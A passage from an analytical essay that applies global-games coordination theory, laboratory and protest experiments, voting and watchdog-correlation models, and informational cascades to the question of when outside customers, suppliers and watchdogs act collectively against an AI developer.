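| 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0% | Carries on |

A developer that could survive losing 70% of its supporters loses only 10% of them, although they could stop it if they all acted. The 10% who act lose 0.4 each, and everyone misses the gain of 0.6 each that stopping it would have brought. Nobody made a mistake, given what they knew. At θ = 0.55 the developer gives way, and the 15% who received the most discouraging signals miss the gain.

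The threshold depends heavily on the cost of acting, c. If c were 0.1, any developer with a strength below 0.9 would give way, and if c were 0.9, only those with a strength below 0.1 would. A developer whose supporters were all casual users would therefore be much easier to stop than one whose customers had all built their software around its models. A government can move the threshold by changing c, but doing so may also reveal what it knows.

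The size of the errors does not affect the threshold. If σ were 0.001 instead of 0.1, outsiders would know θ almost perfectly, but the developer would still survive at any strength above 0.6. This is odd, because with no errors, the developer could either survive or fail at strengths up to 1.

The explanation is that, however small the errors are, the outsider at the cutoff has no idea whether most others received higher or lower signals than its own. In the example, θ is equally likely, to this outsider, to be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.72, and over that range the share of others who act falls evenly from 100% to 0%. So every level of participation is equally likely. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002) calls this a "Laplacian" belief and credits Morris and Shin with pointing it out. Under this belief, the chance that participation exceeds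 θ is 1 − θ, so an outsider should act if 1 − θ is greater than c. This rule of thumb requires no knowledge of σ or Ψ.

### Why the other outcome unravels

The derivation assumed that everyone uses a cutoff. A second argument shows that careful reasoning rules out every other strategy. It starts with outsiders whose evidence is so extreme that their best choice doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

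In the example, an outsider with a signal below 0.02 sees more than a 40% chance that θ is below 0, in which case the developer will give way even if nobody acts, so this outsider acts. Everyone else can work that out. If all outsiders with signals below 0.02 act, any developer with a strength below 0.1 will lose enough supporters to give way. An outsider with a signal below 0.12 then sees more than a 40% chance of success and acts as well. Developers with strengths up to 0.18 then give way, which persuades outsiders with signals up to 0.20 to act. The signal cutoff keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps and approaches 0.62.

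The same reasoning applies to outsiders with high signals. An outsider with a signal above 1.02 sees less than a 40% chance that θ is below 1, so it would stay out even if it expected everyone else to act. Developers with strengths above 0.93 are then out of danger, so outsiders with signals above 0.95 stay out too, and the boundary keeps falling towards 0.62. Lukyanov attributes the two sequences to the outsiders with the most optimistic and the most pessimistic beliefs. Because the sequences meet, only one pattern of behaviour is left.

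The argument works only if outsiders think the developer could be so weak that it would give way unprompted, and also think it could be so strong that it would survive losing everyone. It need not actually be either. A developer about to abandon a project for its own reasons would be weak in this sense, and one with unlimited state funding would be strong. If it were common knowledge that θ was between 0.3 and 0.9, neither chain of reasoning could start.

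Private evidence must also be precise enough relative to public evidence, since strong public evidence can make both outcomes possible again. The argument requires actions to be strategic complements, because each step relies on outsiders becoming more willing to act when they expect others to.

The model also assumes that outsiders are all the same size. Anthropic's cloud suppliers are few and large, and losing one would do more damage than losing thousands of individual subscribers. One could weight the share that acts by how much support each outsider provides, but an outsider large enough to change that share noticeably would also have to consider its own effect on the outcome, which the model leaves out.

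### From two players to a currency crisis

Carlsson and van Damme introduced the idea in 1993 for games with two players and two choices. They showed that when players see the payoffs with small independent errors, only the "risk-dominant" equilibrium remains. With two identical players, that is the choice each would make if it thought the other was equally likely to make either choice.

Currency attacks had seemed impossible to predict. In Maurice Obstfeld's models, traders who expect a devaluation sell the currency, which makes it more expensive for the central bank to defend, so when the economy is in an intermediate condition, a peg can fall because traders expect it to. Morris and Shin applied Carlsson and van Damme's method to this problem in 1998. Their model had countless small traders, each with a private estimate of the economy's condition, and the stronger the economy, the larger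 the share of traders needed for a successful attack. Only one equilibrium remained in their model. Angeletos and colleagues take the formulas for θ\* and x\* from a more general treatment that Morris and Shin published in 2003, and list later applications to bank runs, debt crises, investment and political change.

Most of this work assumes errors that follow a bell curve or are spread evenly. Outsiders often have a count instead, such as the number of incidents they have heard about. Vasconcelos and Touri study signals that are counts, and their main application is bacteria that sense one another's molecules. They find conditions under which an equilibrium with cutoffs still exists, but do not show that it is the only one.

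### What people do in the laboratory

Few people reason through twenty steps. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely got beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the running example, three steps of reasoning from each end would settle the choice only for outsiders with signals below about 0.20 or above about 0.90, so most of the outsiders who matter would still be undecided. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the solution describes real behaviour.

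*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004) reports 25 sessions that Heinemann and colleagues ran in Frankfurt and Barcelona between November 2000 and June 2001, with 345 students, 15 to a session. Without any mention of attacks or speculation, students chose between a safe option, A, which paid a fixed 20 or 50 points, and a risky one, B, which paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90. Choosing B corresponds to acting, and a high Y corresponds to a weak target, because fewer people were needed and the reward was larger. When Y was 40, B paid only if at least 10 of the 15 chose it in the harder version, or 6 in the easier one.

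In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw a private number within 10 of Y. Every student made 160 decisions, in 16 rounds of ten, and after each round learned how many students had chosen B and whether B had paid off.

Among students new to the game, 92% of strategies were consistent with a sensible cutoff, meaning that a student chose A below some number and B above it. Cutoffs became more common as students learned the game, rising from about 11 of the 15 students in a session in the first round to at least 13 by the last four rounds. Heinemann and colleagues think cutoffs are natural because a cutoff is the best reply to almost any reasonable guess about what the others will do, so nobody has to work through the chain of reasoning.

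The cutoffs themselves were not quite where the theory put them. Students with a lower cutoff were readier to act.

| Safe payoff | Version | Predicted cutoff, private numbers | Average cutoff, private numbers | Average cutoff, everyone sees Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | Harder | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | Easier | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | Harder | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

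The prediction for private numbers was accurate when the safe payoff was 20, but when it was 50, students took the risk at numbers well below the predicted cutoff. The cutoffs still rose, as predicted, when the safe option paid more and, with private numbers, when success needed more people. Only two sessions of each kind used the easier version, so those rows are less reliable.

The sessions in which everyone saw Y fit the theory less well. With a safe payoff of 20 in the harder version, a group could in principle have settled on any cutoff between 20 and 76, but the nine groups of newcomers all settled between about 31 and 48. They also coordinated faster than groups with private numbers and succeeded at values of Y that were 2.45 points lower on average. Common knowledge made attacks a little more likely without making them less predictable. This is some evidence against the worry that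 full information about a developer would make everyone's behaviour arbitrary, at least for groups of 15 people who get plenty of practice.

No group settled on a cutoff that needed more than 12 of its 15 members. Heinemann and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which pairs managed to cooperate when everyone was needed, but groups of 14 to 16 never did. Judging by these results, a campaign that depends on almost all of a developer's customers looks hopeless, though two or three cloud companies might manage to act together.

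Cutoffs also depended on which game a group played first. Groups that started with the safe payoff of 50, where success needed fewer people, later set a cutoff about 5 points lower in the game with a safe payoff of 20 than groups that started with 20. One explanation Heinemann and colleagues offer is that early success taught students to trust the group.

The main reason for caution is that people considering a boycott of OpenAI do not get 16 rounds of practice with the same group. Their position is closer to the students' first round, when about 4 of the 15 had no consistent cutoff. The students also risked a few cents on each decision and had no opinion about whether the target deserved to fall.

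In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino tested how behaviour changes as private evidence gets better, which Heinemann and colleagues had not done. They put 202 students at New York University in pairs that stayed together for 50 rounds. The risky choice cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded. For values of θ from 0 to 100, it succeeded only if both students chose it. One group saw θ exactly, and the others saw it with a typical error of 1, 10 or 20.

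In this game, unlike the running example, the predicted cutoff depends on the size of the errors. Everyone knew that θ averaged 50, well above the cost of 18, and a student with a less accurate signal should rely more on that average, which favors acting. So the predicted cutoff was 18.7 with the largest errors, 28.3 with medium ones and 35.3 with the smallest. A lower cutoff means more readiness to act.

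The students did the reverse, with average cutoffs of 36.2 for the largest errors, 40.4 for medium ones and 27.4 for the smallest. When students saw θ exactly, more than three quarters of them used a cutoff of 18, which gives the pair the best possible outcome. Students with the smallest errors earned an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory.

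In separate sessions, 58 of the 202 students also reported what they thought θ was and how likely their partner was to take the risk. Their estimates of θ were mostly accurate, but students with precise signals overestimated their partner's willingness to act, and those with vague signals underestimated it. They seem to have confused uncertainty about θ with uncertainty about their partner, and wrongly treated being sure of θ as a reason to be sure of their partner.

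If outsiders make the same error, precise evidence about a developer's weakness would lead more of them to act than the formula implies, and vague evidence would lead fewer to act. Most outsiders now have vague evidence. Szkup and Trevino warn that their results show the direction of the effect but not its size, because pairs coordinate more easily than larger groups. They suspect that larger groups could make the pessimism worse.

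In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, Szkup and Trevino (2025) let people choose how precise their information would be, both in a game with others and in a similar task done alone. People bought too much information in both, but relied too heavily on their private information only in the game. A supplier with inside knowledge of a developer might likewise rely too much on that knowledge to predict what other suppliers will do.

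### When more support makes people stay at home

In all these experiments, the rules made participants' actions strategic complements. The Hong Kong protest experiment tested whether people outside the laboratory are also more willing to act when they expect more others to act. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *Protests as Strategic Games* that much recent theory of protest, including work using global games, assumes that they are.

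Cantoni and colleagues studied the march that Hong Kong's democracy movement held every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked university students whether they planned to go, and had them guess what percentage of the students in the study did. About 17% said they planned to go. On 30 June the researchers told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, then asked all of them how many would actually turn up, with a small payment for accurate guesses. Two weeks after the march they asked who had gone. 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

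Most of them had not known the 17% figure. Learning it was good news for some and bad news for others, which is why the experiment is convincing.

| | Students who had guessed below 17% (873) | Students who had guessed above 17% (361) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the figure on expected turnout | Up 4.5 percentage points | Down 9.5 points |
| Effect on their own attendance | Down 2.1 points | Up 6.4 points |
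| Attendance among those not told | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Both effects have the signs expected of strategic substitutes. The rise in attendance among those who had guessed high is strong, but the fall among those who had guessed low is only weakly significant. Attendance was low throughout, at 3% of the whole sample, so the percentages are based on a few dozen marchers.

If students had taken high turnout as a sign that the cause was good, or had tried to please the researchers, they would have followed the crowd, so neither explanation fits the result. Students reported their own attendance, but separate tests suggested that they were willing to be honest even about sensitive political views, such as support for Hong Kong's independence.

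A more technical weakness is that participants were paid for guesses within two points of the truth. Cantoni and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages people to give the most likely figure rather than an average. A student deciding whether to march might care more about the chance of a very large or very small turnout, which that figure does not show.

Cantoni and colleagues find some evidence for three reasons why students behaved this way. One is that a big march benefits everyone who wants democracy, including those who stay at home, so a student who expects a good turnout may feel unneeded. Another is fear, since students thought the police were more likely to crack down on a larger march. The third is reputation, because joining a small march is a stronger sign of a person's convictions than joining a large one. Students who decided to go after learning that turnout would be lower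 than they had thought had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views than other marchers' friends had.

The first and third reasons also apply fairly easily to AI developers. Customers can free ride too, and someone who gives up a popular chatbot in protest stands out more if few others do the same. Fear of a crackdown matters less to customers, who can usually cancel without being punished.

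The Hong Kong result may not apply to every campaign. Cantoni and colleagues think it reflects a long-running movement in a place that protected basic rights of expression, and that people's actions may mostly be complements in a single confrontation that ends with either the fall of a dictator or the end of the movement. *Protest Puzzles* (Shadmehr 2021) presents a model that produces this difference. In the model, people are mostly tempted to free ride when a movement has a modest goal, so their actions are substitutes. When the movement aims to topple the regime, the need to coordinate dominates and their actions become complements. By analogy, announcing how many had already joined might hurt a campaign to make a developer publish its test results but help one to make it stop training new models altogether.

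### What free riding does to the threshold

Now suppose outsiders can free ride, so that one who stays out still enjoys a share s of the gain if the action succeeds. If p is the chance of success, acting is worthwhile only if p(1 − s) is greater than c. This has the same effect as raising the cost from c to c/(1 − s), so the developer gives way if its strength is below 1 − c/(1 − s).

With c = 0.4 and no free riding, the threshold was 0.6. If outsiders who don't act get a quarter of the gain, it falls to about 0.47, and if they get half, it falls to 0.2. Once they get 60% or more, nobody acts unless the developer would have given way anyway. The rest of the solution is unaffected, because outsiders remain more willing to act when success is more likely.

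This does not reproduce what happened in Hong Kong, where expecting more marchers made students less willing to go. That effect requires people to think their own contribution can matter, but matters less once enough others have joined. Suppose that three cloud companies supply a developer, that it gives way if at least two leave, and that all three then gain 1. Leaving costs 0.4. A supplier's departure makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two leaves. If each of those two leaves independently with probability q, the chance of that is 2q(1 − q), which exceeds the 0.4 cost of leaving only when q is between about 28% and 72%.

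So the supplier would stay if it thought the others were either unlikely to leave or almost certain to. An organiser could therefore lose its support by telling it that the others had nearly decided to leave. The elimination argument also fails here, because it requires each new group of participants to make the next more willing to join, and beyond a certain point these suppliers become less willing. There can still be equilibria, such as any two of the three leaving while the third stays, but the theory no longer predicts which one will occur.

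How well the threshold of 1 − c describes a campaign therefore depends on who is taking part. It fits investors best, since selling shares before the price falls benefits only those who sell, and a shareholder who expects others to sell has a strong reason to sell quickly. It fits competing suppliers less well, and it fits ordinary users worst because they can free ride almost completely. Under the model, users would never boycott. Some do, so they must get something from taking part that the payoff table omits. In a survey of 59 people who joined the 2017 Hong Kong march, 27 gave as a reason that being politically active was an important part of their identity, while 28 believed the march would bring political change.

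## Acting against a developer that is not dangerous

The threshold of 1 − c is the same for dangerous and harmless developers because every success is a gain of 1 in the payoff table. In practice, people who force a harmless company to give way may wish they had failed.

Suppose instead that success is worth 1 if the developer is dangerous and −L if it is safe, where L might be the loss of a good product or of a customer that paid its bills. If outsiders put the chance of danger at m, success is worth on average

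V = m − (1 − m)L

An outsider who puts the chance of success at p should now act only if pV is greater than c. This is equivalent to raising the cost from c to c/V, so the developer gives way if its strength is below 1 − c/V, provided that outsiders agree on m and that the developer's strength is unrelated to whether it is dangerous. With c = 0.1 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.9 if outsiders are sure that the developer is dangerous and 0.5 if they think there is a 60% chance that it is. If they think the chance is below 55%, nobody should act, even if success is certain.

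Take four developers that outsiders think are each 60% likely to be dangerous, and suppose that the errors in judging strength are tiny.

| Developer | Strength | Outcome | Value to each outsider if all had acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and harmless | 0.3 | Gives way | −1.1 |
| Weak and dangerous | 0.3 | Gives way | 0.9 |
| Strong and harmless | 0.8 | Carries on | −1.1 |
| Strong and dangerous | 0.8 | Carries on | 0.9 |

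The outsiders regret bringing down the weak, harmless developer and miss the strong, dangerous one.

The errors get worse if dangerous developers tend to be stronger, which is plausible because θ includes a developer's determination to hold on. Suppose 10% of developers are dangerous, and half of the safe ones but only a quarter of the dangerous ones are weak enough to fall. Then about 5% of the developers that fall are dangerous, compared with 10% of all developers.

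Some outsiders have no reason to care about m. An investor who bets that a developer's share price will fall makes money from a successful campaign even if the developer was harmless. For that investor, V is always 1 and the old threshold applies.

### What it means that others agree

Outsiders usually have different evidence about the danger, so they will not agree on m. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011), in *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, studied this problem for protests and revolutions, where citizens do not know whether a new regime would be better than the old one. Shadmehr and Bernhardt, in *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation*, set out the two-player case. Both players must act for the action to succeed, a player who acts alone pays a penalty μ (mu), and each has a private signal about V. If inaction is worth 0, a player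 should act when

Pr(the other acts) × E(V, given that the other acts) − Pr(the other does not act) × μ > 0

The middle term is the average value of success in the cases where the other player also acts. A player's decision affects the outcome only in those cases, so the player should judge the developer as if it already knew that the other had chosen to act.

In an invented example, two cloud suppliers serve a developer that has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Each supplier has a 70% chance of finding alarming evidence if the developer is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. Stopping a dangerous developer is worth 1 to each supplier, and stopping a safe one is worth −2. A supplier that leaves while the other stays loses 0.2. A supplier with alarming evidence puts the chance of danger at 60%, so stopping the developer is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to it, and on its own evidence it should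 stay.

But suppose the other supplier leaves only if it also has alarming evidence. If both leave, both have seen something alarming, so the chance of danger is 84% and success is worth 0.52. There is a 50% chance that the other supplier leaves, and leaving alone loses 0.2. Leaving is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.52 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the first supplier, so it should leave.

Now suppose the other supplier would leave on any pretext. The first supplier would never be the only one to leave, but it would learn nothing from the other's departure, so success would again be worth −0.2 and it should stay. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011) similarly find that a citizen who is too willing to revolt reduces other citizens' incentive to revolt. They also find that less accurate information about the value of success can make a revolt more likely, and that public signals from other citizens can make it less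 likely.

Unlike the last section's model, this one can have more than one equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium for nobody to act, and if μ is high enough, this is the only equilibrium in which players use a simple cutoff. There can also be odd equilibria in which players act on moderately alarming evidence but not on the most alarming evidence, because each expects the other to hold back then.

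*Vanguards in Revolution* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt 2014) models an activist group that moves first and a citizen who then decides whether to join. The more eager the group is for revolution, the weaker the evidence on which it acts, so the citizen needs stronger evidence of their own before joining. A regime may therefore be safer facing an extreme group than a moderate one. By analogy, a campaign group that denounces every AI developer should persuade fewer customers to join any one boycott than a group that rarely calls for one.

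The activists in this model also have a reason to let the citizen refuse, because the citizen may know something that would save them from a successful revolution that turns out badly. They therefore punish refusal only enough to make the citizen's stakes equal to their own. Campaigners who shame every customer into leaving similarly lose the benefit of what those customers know.

### Deterrence as a classification problem

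When several outsiders have evidence about a developer, requiring fewer of them to agree before they act makes them more likely to act against a dangerous developer, but also more likely to act against a safe one. Aambø (2026) analysed this trade-off in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, for a coalition of states that jointly own a deterrent, such as nuclear weapons, and must vote on whether to retaliate. The paper isn't about AI.

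The adversary's type T is 1 if it is aggressive, meaning it is planning an attack, and 0 if it is peaceful. Each coalition member i receives a signal and votes to retaliate if the signal is 1. The signal is 1 with probability p_i if the adversary is aggressive and q_i if it is peaceful. Votes can carry different weights, and the coalition retaliates if the weighted total reaches a threshold τ. R(τ) is the probability of retaliating against a real attack, and F(τ) is the probability of retaliating by mistake. An aggressive adversary that would gain B from an unpunished attack and lose C from a punished one attacks only if R is less than B/(B + C).

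Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes of four members, using 14 sets of values for p and q. The score was the probability that a real attack receives a higher vote total than a false alarm, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Equal votes averaged 0.932, while giving one member the whole decision averaged 0.719. Giving more weight to members assumed to have better intelligence scored 0.931. It did better than equal votes when those members were in fact better informed, and worse when they were not.

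Aambø chose the threshold that maximised R − F, the rate of retaliation against real attacks minus the rate of retaliation when there was no attack. With equal votes, this threshold was two out of four. The coalition then retaliated against about 92% of real attacks and 12% of the time when there was none (these figures leave out one case in which the signals were almost random). An adversary would attack only if its gain were more than about 11.5 times its loss. Aambø calls the two-out-of-four threshold majority rule, although the paper defines a majority as more than half.

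Unlike such a coalition, outside actors rarely choose their threshold, because the developer's strength sets it. With five equally important suppliers, three must leave if the developer's strength is 0.5, and all five must leave if it is 0.9. A very strong developer is in effect protected by a unanimity rule, whether it is safe or dangerous. Outsiders can set their own rule only if they agree on it beforehand, for instance by pledging to act together.

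Maximising R − F also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight and does not account for how rare dangerous developers are. Both problems matter a great deal when most developers are safe.

### Five watchdogs

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of developers are dangerous and that five watchdogs examine each developer independently. Each watchdog flags a dangerous developer with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. The chance that at least three watchdogs flag a dangerous developer is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five flags, which is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837. The same method gives the rest of the table.

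| Flags needed | Dangerous developers caught | Safe developers wrongly hit | Chance that a developer so flagged is dangerous | Best rule if missing a danger is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% | 14% | 130 to 1,200 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 26% | 29% | 14 to 130 |
| 3 | 83.7% | 5.8% | 62% | 1.5 to 14 |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.7% | 90% | 0.16 to 1.5 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.03% | 98% | 0.02 to 0.16 |

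The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rules. Out of 1,000 developers, lowering the requirement from three flags to two would catch about 13 more dangerous ones, but outsiders would also act against about 184 more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous developer is at least 14 times as bad as acting against a safe one. If it were more than about 1,200 times as bad, outsiders should act against every developer, even those with no flags.

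Only 62% of the developers flagged by the three-flag rule are dangerous. The rule flags only a small share of safe developers, but there are nine safe developers for every dangerous one. The 62% is an average over developers with three, four or five flags. Among those with exactly three, only 40% are dangerous.

These figures assume that each watchdog reports what it sees. But a watchdog that cares about the result should consider when its flag would change anything, as the cloud suppliers did. If one flag is enough to trigger action, a watchdog with alarming evidence puts the chance of danger at 28%. But its flag only matters if the other four saw nothing alarming, and then the chance is below 1%. If all five flags are needed, a watchdog that has seen nothing alarming puts the chance at 4%. But its silence only matters if the other four have all raised flags, and then the chance is 86%,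 so it should raise its flag too. Unanimous flags from strategic watchdogs would therefore indicate a lower chance of danger than the 98% in the table.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which any one person can go ahead with an initiative alone. Each person estimates its value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about one half. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so the group can make this mistake even though nobody in it is selfish or biased. To correct for this, each of the four should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The same reasoning applies in reverse when an action needs everyone and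 one person can block it.

### When the watchdogs share a source

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that majority votes become more reliable as a group grows, if its members judge independently and are each right more than half the time. With 15 independent watchdogs instead of five, a majority rule would lead to action against 95% of dangerous developers and only 0.4% of safe ones. Real watchdogs, however, often read the same leaked memo or rely on the same former employee, so their judgments are not independent.

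Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a standard model of this. Each voter copies a common source with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the source is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². Suppose each of the five watchdogs copies the same source half the time, so that the correlation is 0.25. Each is still right as often as before. Here is what happens to the group:

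| | Independent watchdogs | Watchdogs that copy one source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous developers with at least three flags | 83.7% | 75.2% |
| Safe developers with at least three flags | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Chance of danger, given at least three flags | 62% | 37% |
| Chance of danger, given all five flags | 98% | 69% |

A developer with three or more flags is now more likely to be safe than dangerous, because when the source wrongly accuses a safe developer, each watchdog flags it with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2.

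Adding watchdogs wouldn't solve the problem. The source wrongly clears a dangerous developer 30% of the time, and each watchdog then has only a 35% chance of flagging it, so most of a very large group will miss it too. A huge group deciding by majority would therefore be as accurate as the source alone, catching 70% of dangerous developers and acting against 20% of safe ones, which is worse than a group of five. A large group would become reliable only if each watchdog copied the source less than about 29% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit and shows that n correlated votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, where γ (gamma) is the correlation. By this formula, five watchdogs with a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than four.

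Measured correlations can be even higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models that graded 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Human watchdogs may be less alike than AI models, but nobody seems to have measured the correlation between the errors of those who follow AI developers.

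There are reasons to expect outside actors' mistakes about a developer to be highly correlated. Posts by the resigning researcher Jacob Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Ten organisations that grew more worried after reading them would all be relying on the same piece of evidence. The November statement against Anthropic is a harder case because, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports, its signatories included two Nobel laureates and both advocates of slowing AI down and supporters of faster progress. People who usually disagree are less likely to make the same mistake. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts Ladha's 1992 result that a majority can become more accurate if different groups tend to err in opposite directions.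 Still, the statement relied heavily on one public fact, the dropped commitment to pause, and supporters of faster progress may have signed for reasons unrelated to danger.

Evidence can also be spread across too many witnesses. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a person who could commit several offences, each seen by only one witness. Witnesses who accuse the person risk retaliation, especially if the accusation fails. A judge convicts if it is likely enough that the person committed at least one offence, and conviction brings a severe punishment. In equilibrium, the judge convicts only if every witness accuses, and the offender responds by committing fewer offences at a time. A witness who sees one then thinks it less likely that the others have seen anything, and is reluctant to accuse alone. Adding witnesses therefore makes their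 reports less informative, even when the judge considers all the reports together.

An AI developer that expected to lose all its customers over any proven breach might likewise confine its misconduct to one area, such as unreleased models, where only one evaluator could see it. Pei and Strulovici suggest two remedies. The judge can rule on each charge separately, although this may acquit someone who is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two offences and so 96% likely to have committed at least one. Or the judge can impose a milder punishment, so that a single accusation is sometimes enough to convict. Customers could similarly move some of their work elsewhere after one credible report instead of waiting for enough evidence to leave completely.

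### Which mistake is worse

The case for acting on weak evidence depends on the size of the possible harm. Boycotting a harmless developer causes financial and job losses, but customers can come back, whereas an AI catastrophe could be irreversible. If a catastrophe were 200 times as bad as a mistaken boycott, the figures in the table above would justify acting on a single flag.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, or to block a joint action alone, when others could do the same. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to them, notes their concession that history does not support the principle. People who broke with their group have often turned out to be right. But acting alone against one developer is unlike most of those cases, since a single watchdog can publish a warning but cannot stop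 anything.

The main drawback of a low threshold is that it weakens developers' incentive to be safe. Suppose a developer can gain B from doing something dangerous and would keep that gain even if outsiders then punished it with a loss of C. Behaving dangerously raises its chance of punishment from F to R, so it will behave safely only if B is less than (R − F)C. This limit is 0.78C if three flags are needed but 0.33C if one is enough, because under the one-flag rule a safe developer is still punished two thirds of the time. The result reverses if outsiders can act early enough to take the gain away as well, because the one-flag rule catches nearly every dangerous developer. A low threshold therefore works better for threats to block a project before it starts than for punishment afterwards.

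The most open companies may also face the most false alarms. A company that publishes its models' break-ins, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer of 2026, gives watchdogs more to object to. In the five-watchdog example, suppose candour raises the chance that a watchdog flags a safe developer from 0.2 to 0.4, while secrecy lowers the chance for a dangerous one from 0.7 to 0.4. Three or more watchdogs would then flag either developer 32% of the time, so the flags would no longer help outsiders tell the two apart. Outsiders can reduce this problem by treating a company's silence as evidence too.

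The effect of a successful campaign depends as much on what happens afterwards as on which developer it targets. Suppose a boycott sends a developer's customers to a randomly chosen rival, which has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the boycotters act on one flag, the customers leave a developer with a 14% chance of being dangerous for one with a 10% chance. If they act on three flags, the chance falls from 62% to 10%. If the customers instead go to a rival that is more dangerous than average, acting on one flag could easily make things worse.

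A safety boycott could send a developer's customers to models with weaker safeguards, and a similar shift may already have started for other reasons. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reported in July 2026 that startup founders, software executives and researchers had begun turning to cheaper models, mainly because Anthropic had released products that competed with its own customers'. Some of the cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lack the safeguards of leading American ones, according to AI executives, who have an interest in saying so.

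The opposite argument is that a careful developer does harm by making AI development look respectable. In a debate that Albergotti describes, the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried about AI but argued that by building it they make it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. If Shapira is right, pressure on the most careful company could do more good than pressure on a reckless one, because other developers would find it harder to dismiss the careful company's withdrawal. Rob Miles, the YouTuber who debated him, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

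People disagree partly about what counts as dangerous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, covers an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt the company, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with choices that went against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi thought that Anthropic looks good to people who believe its methods can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. Someone who believes they can't would not regard a successful campaign against Anthropic as a false alarm, even if the company had behaved well by its own standards.

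Shapira's argument depends on other developers slowing down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rival states, notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides, so neither gains ground. Outsiders could copy this by setting the same condition for every developer, such as by refusing to buy from any company that doesn't admit independent evaluators. A careful developer would lose little by meeting that condition, and less careful rivals could not win its customers without meeting it too.

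## How action spreads from one outsider to the next

In most of the models so far, outsiders choose simultaneously, without seeing what others do, but in practice they often choose one after another. A hospital considering dropping a developer's AI models may read that a bank has already done so, and wonder what the bank knew. Researchers use "cascade" for two different processes in which one departure can lead to others, and a bank run is often described in the same terms. These three processes have different causes, so different things stop them.

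| | Why a follower acts | What would stop it | An example with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational cascade | Earlier departures look like evidence against the developer | New public evidence | A firm that cannot test a model copies firms that seem to know more |
| Threshold cascade | Enough others have left to make leaving worthwhile | Too few people willing to go next | Users join a campaign once it looks big |
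| Run | Those who leave last lose most | A guarantee for those who stay | Lenders demand their money before it runs out |

Different ways that action spreads can look alike, because each can end with nearly everyone doing the same thing. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls that outcome a herd. A herd can also form without a cascade, for instance when people share all their evidence and it points clearly one way.

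### Reading evidence into other people's choices

Two papers introduced informational cascades independently in 1992. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch describe a cascade as a situation in which a person does best to ignore their own evidence and copy those who went before. Abhijit Banerjee called much the same thing herd behaviour.

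Suppose a developer is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and its business customers decide one at a time whether to leave. Each customer has private evidence that is right two-thirds of the time, and can see what earlier customers did but not why. It leaves if danger seems more likely than safety, and follows its own evidence if the two seem equally likely.

A bank decides first. It finds something alarming and leaves. A law firm decides next. If it also finds something alarming, it leaves. If it finds something reassuring, that cancels out the bank's evidence, so the chance of danger returns to 50% and the law firm stays. Either way, its choice shows what it found.

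Suppose both have left. A hospital deciding next can infer that both found something alarming, which puts the chance of danger at 80%. If the hospital's own evidence is reassuring, the chance is still 67%, so it leaves anyway. A university that comes after the hospital learns nothing from the hospital's departure, because the hospital would have left whatever it had found. The university is in the same position, so it leaves too, as does every later customer.

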